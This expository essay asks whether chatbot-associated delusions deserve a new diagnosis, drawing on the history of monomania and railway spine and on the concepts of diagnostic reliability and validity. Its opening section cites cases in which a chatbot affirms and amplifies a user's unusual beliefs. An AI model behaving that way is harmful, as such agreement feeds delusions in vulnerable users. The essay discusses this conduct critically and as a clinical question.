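# What discarded psychiatric diagnoses teach about naming AI-related mental illness

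## What a psychiatric diagnosis claims and how it is tested

Psychiatrists now see patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with a chatbot. In the typical case described in *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026), a person begins with everyday use and drifts into unusual beliefs that the chatbot affirms and amplifies. The clinician must either record an existing diagnosis, such as schizophrenia or acute and transient psychotic disorder (a short psychosis with a sudden onset), and note the chatbot as a circumstance, or use a new name. Journalists already use "AI psychosis", but no diagnostic manual recognises it.

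Au Yeung and colleagues expect that a new name for AI-related mental illness would prompt clinicians to ask about chatbot use and help researchers count cases uniformly. They also warn that it could turn a collection of anecdotes into an illness too early. Doctors have made many such decisions, and some of the names they chose, such as monomania and railway spine, are no longer used. A diagnosis is a claim about the patients who receive it, and psychiatrists have developed ways to test that claim.

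### Psychosis, delusion, and the difference between form and content

Psychosis is a state of losing touch with shared reality, and its signs are delusions, hallucinations or disordered thought. Psychiatrists rely on two manuals, the DSM, published by the American Psychiatric Association, and the ICD, published by the World Health Organization (WHO). Nielsen and Osler (2026) point out in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that the current editions usually leave psychosis undefined, and that the ICD-11 only lists its features.

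Delusion has a firmer definition. It is a fixed belief that does not yield to contrary evidence. Suppose a man is certain that his neighbours are spying on him. When his sister shows him that the house next door has been empty for a year, he concludes that the spies have learned to hide. ICD-11 adds that the belief must not be normal in the person's culture. Delusions are still hard to distinguish from religious convictions, superstitions and conspiracy theories, which can also withstand evidence, so a clinician has to judge a belief against the person's background and way of life.

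The German psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers separated the form of an experience from its content. A person can see a white mouse, remember one, imagine one or hallucinate one. The content is the same each time, but the form differs. Jaspers warned that content is a poor guide to which illness a person has. The belief that one's neighbours are spying, for example, occurs in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, which may need different treatment.

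Delusions have long taken their content from the machines of the day. An account from 1810 describes a patient, James Tilly Matthews, who was convinced that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. In the early 2000s psychiatrists debated whether the experience of being a webcam was a new form of psychosis. Nielsen and Osler therefore hold that a delusion about AI is new only in its content. Au Yeung and colleagues accept that delusions about technology are old, but they think these ones develop in a new way, because a chatbot replies and its replies help to build the belief. That is a claim about process and cause, so the content of the delusions can neither prove nor refute it.

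### From case report to criteria

Most new diagnoses begin with a doctor who notices something unusual and publishes a case report, an account of one or a few patients with no comparison group. Other doctors recognise the pattern and publish their own cases. Someone then proposes that the shared symptoms form a syndrome, a set of symptoms that tend to occur together, and names it. Researchers write criteria so that others can identify the same kind of patient, and eventually a committee decides whether the syndrome belongs in a diagnostic manual.

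A single well-documented case report can establish that something happens and record the order of events, which later researchers need. But case reports cannot show how often it happens. Au Yeung and colleagues note that dramatic cases are more likely to reach journalists and journals, and that nobody has good figures on the many people who use chatbots intensively without apparent harm. ChatGPT alone had a reported 800 million weekly users in 2025. Some adults develop psychotic illness every week regardless of chatbot use, so some of those users would fall ill after long chatbot conversations even if the conversations had no effect.

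A case report also cannot settle why the patient became ill. The conversations may have caused the delusion, or an illness already under way may have driven the patient to spend whole nights with the chatbot, which then gave the delusion its subject. Both histories can look the same in the report. To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow heavy users and similar people who do not use chatbots, and compare how many in each group develop psychosis.

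The lack of a rate also weakens arguments on the other side. Nielsen and Osler suggest that if chatbots could bring on psychosis in people with no earlier illness, we might expect clinics to see far more cases. But if chatbots did this to one user in 100,000, there would be 8,000 patients among 800 million users, spread so widely that most psychiatrists would never see one.

When researchers write diagnostic criteria, they nearly always list symptoms, because the causes of most mental disorders are unknown. Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, compare psychiatry with most of medicine two centuries ago. Tuberculosis of the lung and lung cancer can look almost identical at the bedside, but doctors know they are separate diseases because tuberculosis involves a bacillus and the two look different under a microscope. Psychiatry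 has few such findings outside conditions such as Huntington's disease, where doctors can identify an abnormal gene.

Syndromes without such a foundation may be discarded as diagnoses. Dropsy was once an accepted diagnosis for patients swollen with retained fluid, but it disappeared when doctors understood the different diseases that caused the swelling. Kendell and Jablensky expect the future of many current psychiatric categories to be uncertain for the same reason.

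A few psychiatric diagnoses, such as post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), name an outside cause, but even there the patient's predisposition seems to matter. "AI-induced psychosis" would be another diagnosis of this kind. Nielsen and Osler compare the phrase, at its worst, to "job loss psychosis", since losing a job may well contribute to a breakdown, but treating it as the whole explanation would be a caricature.

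### Reliability: whether clinicians agree

Explicit diagnostic criteria are fairly recent in psychiatry. According to *The Development of the Feighner Criteria*, psychoanalysts dominated American psychiatry in the 1950s, and the profession had little interest in diagnosis. Washington University was an exception. In 1967 a trainee there, John Feighner, urged a group of colleagues to meet and review earlier work on diagnosis. The group, which was led by Eli Robins and included Samuel Guze, began writing its own criteria within a year. The third edition of the DSM, published in 1980, spread the use of explicit criteria across the profession.

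The immediate gain was in reliability, which is the degree to which different clinicians give the same patient the same diagnosis. Researchers usually measure it with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians each give a certain diagnosis to one patient in ten. If they decided at random, they would agree on 82 per cent of patients, with both saying yes for 1 per cent and both saying no for 81 per cent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, kappa is only 0.5, because 91 per cent is halfway between chance agreement and perfect agreement.

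Before the fifth edition of the DSM came out, researchers tested some of its diagnoses at eleven academic centres. Two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, in their usual manner and without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) contains the results. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.67 for PTSD, 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for major depression and almost exactly zero for mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, a newly proposed diagnosis. Although every centre used the same criteria, kappa for major depression ranged from 0.13 at one centre to 0.42 at another. The researchers used a generous scale, on which anything from 0.40 to 0.59 counted as "good".

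Agreement between clinicians does not make a diagnosis correct. Two doctors with thermometers will agree very well on who has a fever, but patients with a fever do not all have the same disease. Without agreement, though, clinicians cannot pick out the same patients, and researchers have no stable group in which to study treatment or prognosis. Agreement on AI-associated delusions cannot be tested yet because clinicians have no shared definition.

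### Robins and Guze's five tests

In 1970 Robins and Guze published *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*, which proposed a five-part method for testing whether a diagnosis is valid, meaning that it picks out a real and distinct condition.

Clinical description covers the symptoms, who tends to fall ill, and what typically happens beforehand. In laboratory studies, researchers look for a measurable finding that the patients share, including results from psychological tests, X-rays and post-mortems. Separation from other disorders means writing rules that exclude patients who have something else. In a follow-up study, researchers trace the patients later, and if many turn out to have a different illness, the original group probably had more than one disorder. A family study shows whether the patients' close relatives have the same disorder unusually often.

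Robins and Guze tried their method on schizophrenia. Some people with that diagnosis recover well. Based on follow-up and family studies, Robins and Guze concluded that this "good prognosis" schizophrenia was a different illness, not a mild form of the same one. That conclusion later supported the DSM's separation of schizophrenia from schizophreniform disorder, a similar but shorter illness. In 1980, Kenneth Kendler, another American psychiatrist, expanded the tests to include evidence such as relapse rates and response to treatment. He used them to argue that delusional disorder, then called paranoia, is probably distinct from schizophrenia.

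Kendell and Jablensky identified a weakness in the tests. Robins and Guze assumed that mental disorders are separate, and asked only where the boundaries between them lay. They treated a raised rate of illness among relatives as strong evidence of a distinct disorder, but traits that vary continuously, such as height, also run in families. Relatives of people with schizophrenia also have raised rates of several other disorders, which is hard to reconcile with a clear boundary.

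### Validity and utility

Kendell and Jablensky therefore proposed a stricter standard. If two syndromes are separate, a plot of many patients by their symptoms will show two clusters with few people in the region between them, which they call a "zone of rarity". On their account, a diagnosis defined by symptoms is valid only if such a zone separates it from neighbouring conditions and from normality. A diagnosis defined by something deeper, such as a gene or a visible change in tissue, is valid if that feature clearly differs from what doctors find in similar conditions. The cause need not be known, and they do not allow for degrees of validity.

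Few psychiatric diagnoses pass such tests. Kendell and Jablensky wrote in 2003 that most attempts to find natural boundaries between related syndromes had failed, though researchers had done few studies of the right kind. Their main example is schizophrenia. Although the diagnosis dates to the nineteenth century, they conclude that nobody can yet call it a valid disease category.

They do not want to discard it. A diagnosis has utility if it gives clinicians substantial information about a patient's prospects or likely response to treatment, or if it gives researchers claims to test, and schizophrenia does this very well. Utility comes in degrees and depends on the user. A diagnosis that is invaluable to a psychiatrist may be of little use to a criminal lawyer, or to a geneticist looking for the inherited basis of psychosis. Utility also depends on how the criteria are worded. The DSM-IV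 definition of schizophrenia predicts a poor outcome well, largely because patients must already have been ill for some time to meet it.

This standard of validity is arguably too high. Kendell and Jablensky concede that other branches of medicine do not generally use zones of rarity, and high blood pressure has no natural boundary with normal blood pressure. "Not shown to be valid" is therefore a weak objection to any one proposed diagnosis, since it applies to major depression too. Utility is a more informative test for an AI-linked diagnosis. Kendell and Jablensky consider a category useful when its implications differ substantially from those of related ones. Knowing that a chatbot was involved would have to give the clinician information about treatment or recovery that a diagnosis of "acute and transient psychotic disorder" does not.

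Even a useful diagnosis carries a risk. Once it is in general use, people tend to treat it as a thing that explains the symptoms, although it began as a summary of them. Kendell and Jablensky call this reification, and they think a precise definition in an official manual encourages it. A label can also change the people who receive it, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called a looping effect.

### How the DSM and the ICD admit a diagnosis

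Anyone may propose a change to the current DSM, the DSM-5-TR. The American Psychiatric Association requires most proposals to include data on validity, reliability and clinical utility, and an account of possible harmful consequences (*Submit Proposals for Making Changes to DSM-5-TR*). A steering committee reviews the evidence and posts the stronger proposals for public comment, and the association's Board of Trustees makes the final decision. The association now makes changes on a rolling basis instead of waiting for a new edition, but additions are still rare. The 2022 text revision added one new disorder, prolonged grief disorder (*APA Releases Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, 2022).

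The ICD has a wider purpose, because governments use it to record all kinds of illness and death. WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation* says that a new category must be useful for the ICD's purposes and that there must be sufficient evidence that the condition exists. Proposals are submitted online, and Stanfill (2023) explains that expert committees then check their scientific and statistical validity and the practical case for them. WHO also ran field studies for the mental disorders in the ICD-11. *Innovations and changes in the ICD-11 classification* (Reed, First and colleagues, 2019) reports that nearly 15,000 clinicians from 155 countries joined the network that tested draft guidelines online, and that other teams tested the guidelines with real patients.

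The two bodies sometimes disagree. The WHO included complex PTSD and compulsive sexual behaviour disorder in the ICD-11, although the American Psychiatric Association had left both out of the DSM-5. A committee's decision is therefore a judgement about evidence and usefulness, which another committee may weigh differently.

According to a January 2026 report carried by WBHM (2026), a public radio station in Alabama, the next version of the DSM will be a "living document" online, with no strict timetable. *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (2026), in Psychiatric Times, objects that the plans leave the basic question of validity unresolved. *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) outlines a four-part assessment, one part of which covers the patient's circumstances, including cultural and environmental influences on health. If the APA adopts that structure,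 a clinician might be able to record heavy chatbot use there, alongside an existing diagnosis, without a new disorder.

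## Monomania in France and Ireland, 1810 to 1880

Monomania was once a standard psychiatric diagnosis but appears in no current manual. The French psychiatrist Étienne Esquirol coined the word around 1810 for patients who had one fixed preoccupation and seemed otherwise sane. In the 1820s his pupils used it to defend people accused of murder. By 1870 doctors in the Paris hospitals had stopped using it. The diagnosis became famous through a few dramatic cases, and its subtypes took their names from the patient's preoccupation, much as "AI psychosis" takes its name from the chatbot.

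### One false idea in a sound mind

Before Esquirol, doctors mostly recognised two kinds of insanity. In mania all the patient's faculties seemed disordered, while in melancholy some of them seemed sound. Patients with melancholy in this sense did not have to be sad, and Esquirol thought the category mixed two conditions. He renamed the gloomy, withdrawn kind lypemania and used monomania for the cheerful, talkative and overconfident kind. In *Des maladies mentales* (1838), Esquirol explains that the typical monomaniac starts from a false principle and reasons from it logically, but on every other subject feels, thinks and acts like anyone else.

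One of Esquirol's patients was a Paris parish priest, M. de R. At about fifty, after several minor troubles, he broke down, recovered after four months of treatment and went back to work for two years. Then he stopped sleeping, went completely deaf and began to hear voices that approved of his conduct and condemned his opponents. In the asylum at Charenton, he believed that God and the angels spoke to him day and night, and that an angel's voice told him each word before he said or wrote it. When the staff refused him better food or his freedom, he cursed them in God's name. Yet he often played games with the asylum's chaplain, whom he had also cursed, and he wrote a volume of verse and prose that Esquirol admired for its clear, connected ideas.

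A patient at the Salpêtrière, a large Paris hospital for women, believed that she controlled the sun, the moon and the clouds, and threatened the doctors with rain when she tired of the hospital. Esquirol also cites a 35-year-old porter who gave up his trade because he was convinced that peace with England had brought him chests of gold and silver from America.

Esquirol named the varieties of monomania after the object of the delusion. A patient who talked of God had religious monomania, one obsessed with love had erotic monomania, and one who worried endlessly about his health had hypochondriacal monomania. His colleague Marc described a fire-setting form and called it pyromania. Other doctors kept adding to the list. *On Monomantia* (1856), a long review in a London journal, includes dipsomania, an irresistible craving for alcohol, and demonomania, the belief that one is possessed by a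 devil. Jaspers later warned against this kind of classification by content.

Esquirol also sorted monomania by the mental faculty that had failed. In intellectual monomania, the patient held false beliefs. In affective monomania, the patient's feelings and character had changed, though he could give plausible reasons for his odd behavior. In instinctive monomania, only the will had failed, and the patient did things that his reason and conscience rejected. Postel and Postel (1988), in *Esquirol et la monomanie homicide*, point out that the division into intelligence, feeling and will was commonplace in the psychology of the time. It was hard to show that each faculty had its own disease.

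The boundaries of the diagnosis also moved. Esquirol insists in one chapter of his 1838 book that monomania and lypemania are too different to share a name, but in another he recommends "monomania" as a general term for every partial delusion, cheerful or sad.

### From rejection to homicidal monomania

Instinctive monomania caused the most trouble because it involved no delusion. Esquirol's teacher, Philippe Pinel, had already described patients who had fits of violent fury but seemed to understand everything, and called their condition mania without delusion. Esquirol did not believe in it at first. In 1805, according to *Esquirol's change of view towards Pinel's mania without delusion*, he questioned whether insane people could commit motiveless violence without a delusion.

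He still held this view in 1818, when he wrote an article on mania for a medical dictionary. He had met many patients who seemed lucid and deplored the acts they felt driven to commit, but all of them admitted to some inner disturbance. Some felt a burning heat rise to the head before the urge came, and others reported a hallucination or false reasoning. One man turned red and heard a voice promise him freedom if he killed his enemy. A mother planned to kill her children because she was convinced that the family was ruined and would have to beg in the street. Esquirol concluded that a delusion was always present at the moment of violence, however briefly, and that doctors who missed it had seen the patient in a lucid interval.

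By 1827 Esquirol had changed his mind. In a note to the French translation of a German book on legal medicine, he accepted that some people kill on a blind, instantaneous impulse, with no delusion, passion or motive. He later wrote that he had been obliged to submit to the facts. His 1838 book describes a man of 32, recently recovered from a brain illness, who walked into the Paris law courts and grabbed the throat of a lawyer he had never met. The next day the man was calm and drew a landscape. He remembered the attack but could not explain it. Esquirol observed him for three months and saw no delusion or improper act.

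That case is weaker than Esquirol thought. He found no delusion afterwards, but under his 1818 theory a brief delusion could have come and gone, and an examination the following day could not show whether there had been one. Many of his other cases came from doctors who had published them while arguing about recent murder trials, so the collection was not a neutral sample. His new position was also not entirely consistent. Within a page of his 1838 book, he says that the understanding is intact in monomania without delusion, and then that it must be impaired to some degree, since otherwise the patient would listen to reason.

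### The trial of Henriette Cornier

Article 64 of the French Penal Code excused anyone who was insane at the time of the act. Esquirol's pupil Étienne-Jean Georget wanted the courts to apply it to monomaniacs, and in 1825 he published a study of several recent murder trials. Léger had lived alone in a cave before he killed a girl and drank her blood. Papavoine had killed two children in the Bois de Vincennes in front of their mother. Lecouffe had killed an old woman and stolen a very small sum from her. Georget argued that men like these were sick and that doctors should deal with them.

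The test case came soon afterwards, in 1825, when a servant named Henriette Cornier cut off the head of Fanny Belon, a girl of nineteen months. Accounts differ on how she knew the family. Postel and Postel call the child's parents Cornier's employers, but Esquirol wrote of a woman who beheaded a child she hardly knew. His version is probably more accurate, because he examined Cornier for the court. The surname Belon is certain, since the prosecutor used it in his speech to the jury.

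Esquirol told the jury that a person with monomania is often reasonable on every subject but one. He described a young woman who was normally devoted to her mother but had once wanted to kill her, during one of the violent states that came with her periods. He also described two women who had shown no sign of madness until they suddenly tried to kill their children, and who then remained insane for a long time. These two cases were poor evidence for an isolated impulse, because the attack may have been the first sign of a general illness.

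Georget defended the diagnosis in a pamphlet. He argued that partial insanity removes all responsibility, however narrow the insanity, and that if there is doubt, it is better to spare a guilty woman than to punish a sick one.

The prosecutor called monomania a phantom and told the jurors to decide on facts, not on metaphysical distinctions. He said the worst criminals would escape if jurors accepted such excuses. Two days earlier, a jury had convicted a gendarme who was drunk when he committed his crime, because he still had enough reason to control his will.

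The prosecutor also asked what would happen to Cornier if the jury found her insane. The court could not imprison her for life. Officials would detain her, but she would have a right to release once she seemed to have recovered. Esquirol had told the court about a man who went free after killing two people, and the prosecutor said he hoped the man would not kill again.

The man was probably a patient whom *Des maladies mentales* calls M. C., a provincial lawyer. In 1819, a few days after leaving Esquirol's care, he killed his wife and her ten-year-old sister in the cellar of his house. He later regained his freedom against the advice of Marc, who had examined him for the police. Two years after that, he tried to throw the woman he lived with out of a window, and he died in an asylum a few days later. The prosecutor's fear was reasonable on this point, whatever one thinks of the diagnosis.

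The jurors did not accept that Cornier was ill. They found her responsible for the killing but decided that she had not planned it, which spared her the guillotine. The court sentenced her to an hour of public exposure, branding on the shoulder with the letters "T. P." and hard labour for life. A journalist noted that she listened to the sentence with complete indifference.

### Homicidal urges after the trial

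Soon after the trial, the Royal Academy of Medicine in Paris discussed at least ten recent cases of people who had struggled with a strong urge to kill their own child. Most were mothers and at least one was a father. One of the women had also wanted to kill her own mother.

Other doctors published similar reports. One described a countrywoman who looked at her ten-day-old baby and suddenly wanted to cut its throat. She put the child in its cradle, fled to the church and confided in her priest, who sent her to a doctor. The doctor had the baby taken from her for a while, and she was better within about a week. Marc reported that a servant in the Humboldt family begged to leave her post because, whenever she undressed the child in her care, the whiteness of its skin gave her an almost irresistible desire to cut the child open.

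Some of these urges followed news of a crime. Esquirol tells of a man who read a newspaper report about the murder of a child and woke the next night with a desire to kill his wife. Esquirol also believed that Cornier's trial had produced, by imitation, many cases of homicidal monomania without delusion. Publicity about her case lasted until at least 1829. Farcy's *Bibliographie de l'histoire de la justice française (1789-2011)* lists a two-page broadsheet from that year that advertised another mother's crime as recalling Cornier's.

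But imitation does not explain every case. In October 1826 a shoemaker's wife consulted Georget because she could not stop thinking about killing her four children. She hid the knives and scissors and stayed at a neighbour's house to keep away from the children. Georget recorded that no account of an extraordinary crime had affected her, and that she had suffered a similar attack three years earlier.

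Someone at the Academy suggested instead that the run of cases arose because doctors had become more aware of such urges, which were no more common than before. This is plausible, because people who had kept quiet about a shameful thought now had a name for it and a doctor who would listen. Nobody at the time could tell whether imitation or better detection explained the cases, because nobody knew how many people had had such thoughts before 1825. Doctors who now see more patients with AI-associated delusions after heavy press coverage have the same problem.

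It is also unclear whether these patients had the same condition as Cornier. They were horrified by the thought of killing, asked for help and, in most of the published cases, harmed nobody. Esquirol placed them on the same scale as the killers, running from a passing wish, through an agonising struggle, to an impulse so sudden that there was no struggle. His evidence for the scale was that the cases could be arranged in that order.

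### A diagnosis for a new profession

The historian Jan Goldstein's *Console and Classify* (1989) connects monomania with the ambitions of doctors who were establishing psychiatry as a profession in France, and describes the fight over the diagnosis as a boundary dispute with lawyers. Monomania suited a new speciality because a court would need an expert to find the one hidden point on which an otherwise sane person was insane, whereas anyone could recognise a raving madman. Huneman (2008) similarly observes that monomania had a "ruling passion" at its centre, which the alienist, as the new specialist in insanity was called, had to uncover.

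Some of the lawyers suspected as much. In 1828 Elias Regnault, an advocate who also belonged to a medical society, published a book attacking the claims of medical experts. He wrote that defence lawyers had turned to monomania as a last resort in desperate cases, doctors had seen it as a new way to win glory, and jurors had gained only new uncertainty. He also asked whether a man who is insane on one subject is responsible for a crime that has nothing to do with it. Regnault doubted that anyone could divide human freedom into two parts, and he thought the doctors had used a learned word to hide the problem.

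The magistrate Dupin warned that the diagnosis could also be used to lock up the innocent, with the Charenton asylum replacing the Bastille. One judge advised that if doctors found a defendant had a monomania for theft, the court should have a monomania for convicting him. Another said that monomania, when it led to capital crimes, should be cured at the Place de Grève, where the guillotine stood.

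Goldstein explains why French psychiatrists defended the diagnosis so fiercely, and Postel and Postel, writing independently as historians of medicine, largely agree. They think forensic psychiatry gained its place in the courts through monomania, and they find it troubling that the profession had to rely on a doctrine with so weak a clinical basis. Goldstein shows that psychiatrists had a motive to believe in monomania, but a profession can also benefit from a true diagnosis, so only a closer look at the patients could show whether they were wrong.

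In an afterword added to the 2001 edition, Goldstein compares monomania with attention deficit disorder. Wells, a child psychiatrist who reviewed that edition, summarises the comparison by saying monomania was thought to involve too much focus of attention, while attention deficit disorder is thought to involve too little.

### Falret's case against monomania

The most damaging attack came from other psychiatrists. As early as 1829, Achille Foville wrote that he had seen only two patients who strictly qualified as monomaniacs, and that even they were sometimes deluded on a wider range of subjects. Five years later he thought there was hardly one true monomaniac among the thousands of patients in the Paris hospitals. He believed doctors had based their descriptions on the word "monomania" instead of on observation.

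Jean-Pierre Falret, another of Esquirol's pupils, set out the objection in full in his 1854 essay "On the non-existence of monomania". The introduction to a modern translation, *'De la non-existence de la monomanie', by Jean-Pierre Falret (1854)*, dates the decline of the diagnosis from this essay.

Falret objected to the method of Esquirol's followers, who based the diagnosis on the most striking idea a patient expressed. He wanted doctors to observe the whole patient, including whatever seemed less interesting. He thought a doctor who did this would always find signs of illness besides the supposedly single delusion, and he challenged the Academy to show him one genuine case of monomania.

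Falret argued that a general diseased state produces and sustains the dominant idea. Believers in monomania, he thought, did not know how to recognise this state and so mistook its most visible symptom for the disease. He warned that a classification built on such symptoms would mislead doctors about insanity in general. He meant his essay as a criticism of Esquirol's whole system as well as of monomania.

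Esquirol, who died in 1840, had already answered part of this. When critics told him that a monomaniac always has some disorder of feeling or will as well as the false idea, he agreed, saying that otherwise the patient would not be mad. But he saw an immense difference between a man who merely believes he is a king and a man who no longer knows where he is, what time it is or who is speaking to him, and he asked whether any doctor would treat them alike. In modern terms, he was defending the diagnosis as useful, while Falret was attacking its validity.

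The psychiatrists of the Société médico-psychologique in Paris debated the question for a year in the mid-1850s, and one participant reported that everybody kept his original opinion. *On Monomantia*, which sides with those who believed in monomania, complains that their opponents reasoned backwards, assuming that the mind is indivisible and concluding that it could not be partly ill. The complaint was fair against the psychiatrist Moreau, who held that a man cannot be half insane. It was less fair to Foville, who had gone through the wards and counted cases.

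The article also describes patients who seem to meet Falret's challenge. A man at the Bicêtre hospital had devoted his life to inventing a perpetual motion machine. His doctor arranged for the famous scientists François Arago and Alexander von Humboldt to tell him that it was impossible. The man wept over his mistake, but as soon as he left them he told his doctor that Arago was wrong and he alone was right. A well-known writer believed for twenty years that his enemies were drying out his brain by magnetism. His conversation was perfectly sane on any subject other than magnetism and certain former friends, and he wrote a book in the asylum.

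Neither side could settle the matter, because Falret could always reply that the doctor had not looked long enough, and defenders of monomania could always reply that Falret had assumed an illness nobody could see. Still, Falret was right about many of the textbook cases. M. de R. heard voices night and day, felt that an angel controlled his speech and had given up the ordinary practices of his religion, so his illness was much wider than one false idea.

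### The rise and fall in Paris and Dublin

*The birth and death of a diagnosis* (Walsh, 2014) traces monomania through French, British and Irish sources. The diagnosis came into use in France in the 1820s and had disappeared from Paris hospitals by 1870. In Dublin, doctors at the Richmond Asylum first entered it in their admission register in 1833. Its use there rose substantially and then fell just as markedly, and the asylum last gave the diagnosis to a newly admitted patient in 1878.

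The diagnosis of monomania appeared in a Dublin asylum, became common and disappeared within 45 years. An illness would be unlikely to come and go that quickly. It is much more likely that similar patients kept coming and the doctors changed the diagnosis they wrote in the register.

Walsh tried to find out what Irish doctors had meant by monomania, but the asylum case books were little help. He concludes that the diagnosis had an uncertain core and fragile boundaries, even more so in Ireland than in France, and that the reasons for its rise and fall are unclear.

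This seems too cautious for Paris. Goldstein's account explains monomania's rise well, because the diagnosis gave psychiatrists a role in court when they were trying to establish themselves, but it explains the fall less well. If psychiatrists had needed monomania only to gain recognition, they could have dropped it in 1838, when France gave them a national asylum system. Some were still defending it in the debate of the mid-1850s. The decline came after Falret's essay and a critical work published in 1852 by another psychiatrist, Bénédict Morel. Postel and Postel also think criticism from within psychiatry did more damage than the lawyers' attacks. Since the debaters did not change their minds, the change probably came from younger doctors who had never learned to rely on the diagnosis.

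Neither explanation accounts for Dublin. The Richmond Asylum diagnosed a new patient with monomania in 1878, 24 years after Falret's essay, and Goldstein's argument concerns the French profession. English-speaking doctors had known the idea for decades. *Homicidal Insanity*, an 1848 article, reports that all medical jurists accepted homicidal monomania, though the article does not fully accept the doctrine. Irish doctors may simply have kept using a familiar term, but Walsh's caution is justified for Ireland. One detail that favours Goldstein is that Dublin's Central Mental Hospital, which held offenders, still gave the diagnosis in 1891, so it survived longest in the setting where psychiatrists had first fought for it.

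### Where the patients went

The closest modern equivalent of pure monomania is delusional disorder, in which a person has one or more lasting delusions but otherwise functions fairly normally. The writer who feared magnetism might well receive that diagnosis today, so Falret went too far if he meant that limited delusions never occur. But Walsh found that the old case descriptions only occasionally match delusional disorder, and most people diagnosed with monomania would now receive a range of other diagnoses.

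Diagnosing patients from short descriptions nearly two centuries old is guesswork, but some cases are easy to guess. Mademoiselle F., another of Esquirol's patients, feared that she might accidentally take something valuable. She rubbed her hands after touching anything, shook out her clothes and took up to three hours to dress. She knew the fear was absurd but could not get rid of it. Madame C. G. was struck by the thought that she had hands and could kill with them. The thought tormented her for seven years, and later she felt compelled to pay for one church mass after another, each said in a particular way.

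| Patients called monomaniacs | Most likely diagnosis today |
|---|---|
| M. de R., who heard angels dictate his words | Schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder |
| The writer who feared magnetism | Delusional disorder |
| Mademoiselle F. and Madame C. G. | Obsessive-compulsive disorder |
| Parents with a sudden urge to kill a child | Obsessive-compulsive disorder, or depression or psychosis after childbirth |
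| People with an irresistible craving for drink | Alcohol dependence |
| People who set fires on impulse, without a motive | Pyromania |

The differences matter for treatment. A mother with obsessive-compulsive disorder who is horrified by the thought of harming her baby is very unlikely to do so, and needs reassurance and therapy. A mother with psychosis after childbirth may be dangerous to herself and the child, and needs urgent care. Under Esquirol's classification, both had homicidal monomania, the diagnosis his pupils offered for Cornier.

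A few of the subtypes survived under narrower rules. Pyromania is still in the DSM, but the diagnosis excludes people who set fires for money, out of revenge or because of a delusion. Erotic monomania survives in part as the erotomanic type of delusional disorder, in which the patient believes that someone is in love with him or her. The clinician first diagnoses delusional disorder, then records what the delusion is about.

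## Railway spine and neurasthenia: illness blamed on new machines

In the second half of the nineteenth century, doctors blamed modern machinery for two common illnesses. Railway spine meant the pain, weakness and change of character that some passengers developed after a train collision, although nobody could find an injury. Neurasthenia, or nervous exhaustion, covered tiredness, headaches, poor sleep, worry and much else. The New York neurologist George Beard, who made the word famous, thought that steam power and the telegraph helped cause it.

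Neither railway spine nor neurasthenia is in the current DSM or ICD, but they failed for different reasons. The railway passengers were ill, but their surgeons were wrong about the cause. Neurasthenia had no clear limits, so doctors could give the diagnosis to almost anyone who felt unwell.

### Erichsen's lectures

By 1864, accidents on British railways were killing 36 people and injuring 700 a year (Grant, 2026, *The rise and fall of railway spine*). The patients who most puzzled doctors had walked away from the wreck, but days or weeks later they could not sleep, dreamed of collisions or lost the use of a limb. One man who had reported no injury gave up work the next day because he saw his fellow passengers' terrified faces whenever he tried to read or write. Charles Dickens, whose train derailed at Staplehurst in 1865, never fully lost his fear of rail travel.

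In the spring of 1866, John Eric Erichsen, a professor of surgery, gave six lectures on railway injuries to students at University College Hospital in London. He published them that year, and in 1875 he revised them and added eight more. In the enlarged book, *On Concussion of the Spine*, he argued that a violent shake could harm the spinal cord without breaking any bone.

He thought the jolt caused an immediate, probably molecular, change in the spinal cord. He believed the cord and its membranes then became inflamed over weeks or months, and that the inflammation might spread to the membranes of the brain. The delay would explain why a passenger could feel well at first, and the spread to the brain would explain why someone with a sore back also lost his memory.

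Erichsen admitted that he did not know what the immediate change was. He compared the patient to a magnet that loses its force when hit with a hammer, although the iron looks the same. He also repeated a watchmaker's remark that a dropped watch usually keeps going if the glass breaks, but has usually stopped if the glass survives. He used this to explain why passengers with a broken arm or leg rarely developed the condition, supposing that the bone had absorbed the force of the accident. A simpler possibility is that a passenger with a broken leg did not need a disputed diagnosis to win compensation.

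Erichsen insisted that the illness was not unique to railways. His oldest case was an eighteenth-century French officer, the Count de Lordat, who walked away from an overturned carriage and grew worse for four years until he died. Erichsen had also seen the same symptoms after riding accidents. He thought a railway collision was only more violent, because it threw the passenger back and forth several times.

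The public still connected the illness with trains. In 1866 the New York Times called railway spine "a new disease". In 1895 a Houston doctor named Red complained in *Some Comments upon Erichsen's "Concussion of the Spine"* that many people had come to think of Erichsen's book as "Erichsen on Railway Spine".

### The case of Mr. J.

Mr. J., a healthy wine merchant of 43, was in a railway collision on 23 August 1864. The impact threw him forwards and then violently back. He climbed out of the ruined third-class carriage, believed he was unhurt and spent two hours helping other passengers. That evening he was excited and restless, his arms and legs tingled, and he could not sleep.

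About nine days later a Worcester doctor, Mr. Everett, found him with violent headaches, confused thoughts and loud noises in his ears. His back hurt only slightly. In the following weeks he began to call people and things by the wrong names, and addressed his wife as "Sir". After three months the fingers of his right hand were contracting several times a day, so tightly that it took force to straighten them. Then the same thing began on the left, and the pain in his back became severe.

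Erichsen first examined Mr. J. in March 1865. Mr. J. walked with his legs apart and felt for the ground with his right foot before putting weight on it. His spine moved as if it were one bone, and he shrieked when the doctors bent his head forward. His claim came to trial at Worcester that spring. Erichsen and two colleagues gave the opinion that concussion of the spine had led to irritation or chronic inflammation of the cord and its membranes, and that recovery was very doubtful.

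The case report is good evidence for the order of events. Mr. J. was well before the collision and never completely well after it, and Erichsen relied on this continuity to link the illness to the collision. But nobody could examine a living man's spinal cord. Erichsen diagnosed inflammation only because the symptoms matched those of spinal meningitis in books from before the railway age.

Mr. J. was probably not faking his symptoms for the jury. In 1873, eight years after the trial, a local doctor reported that his condition had not improved.

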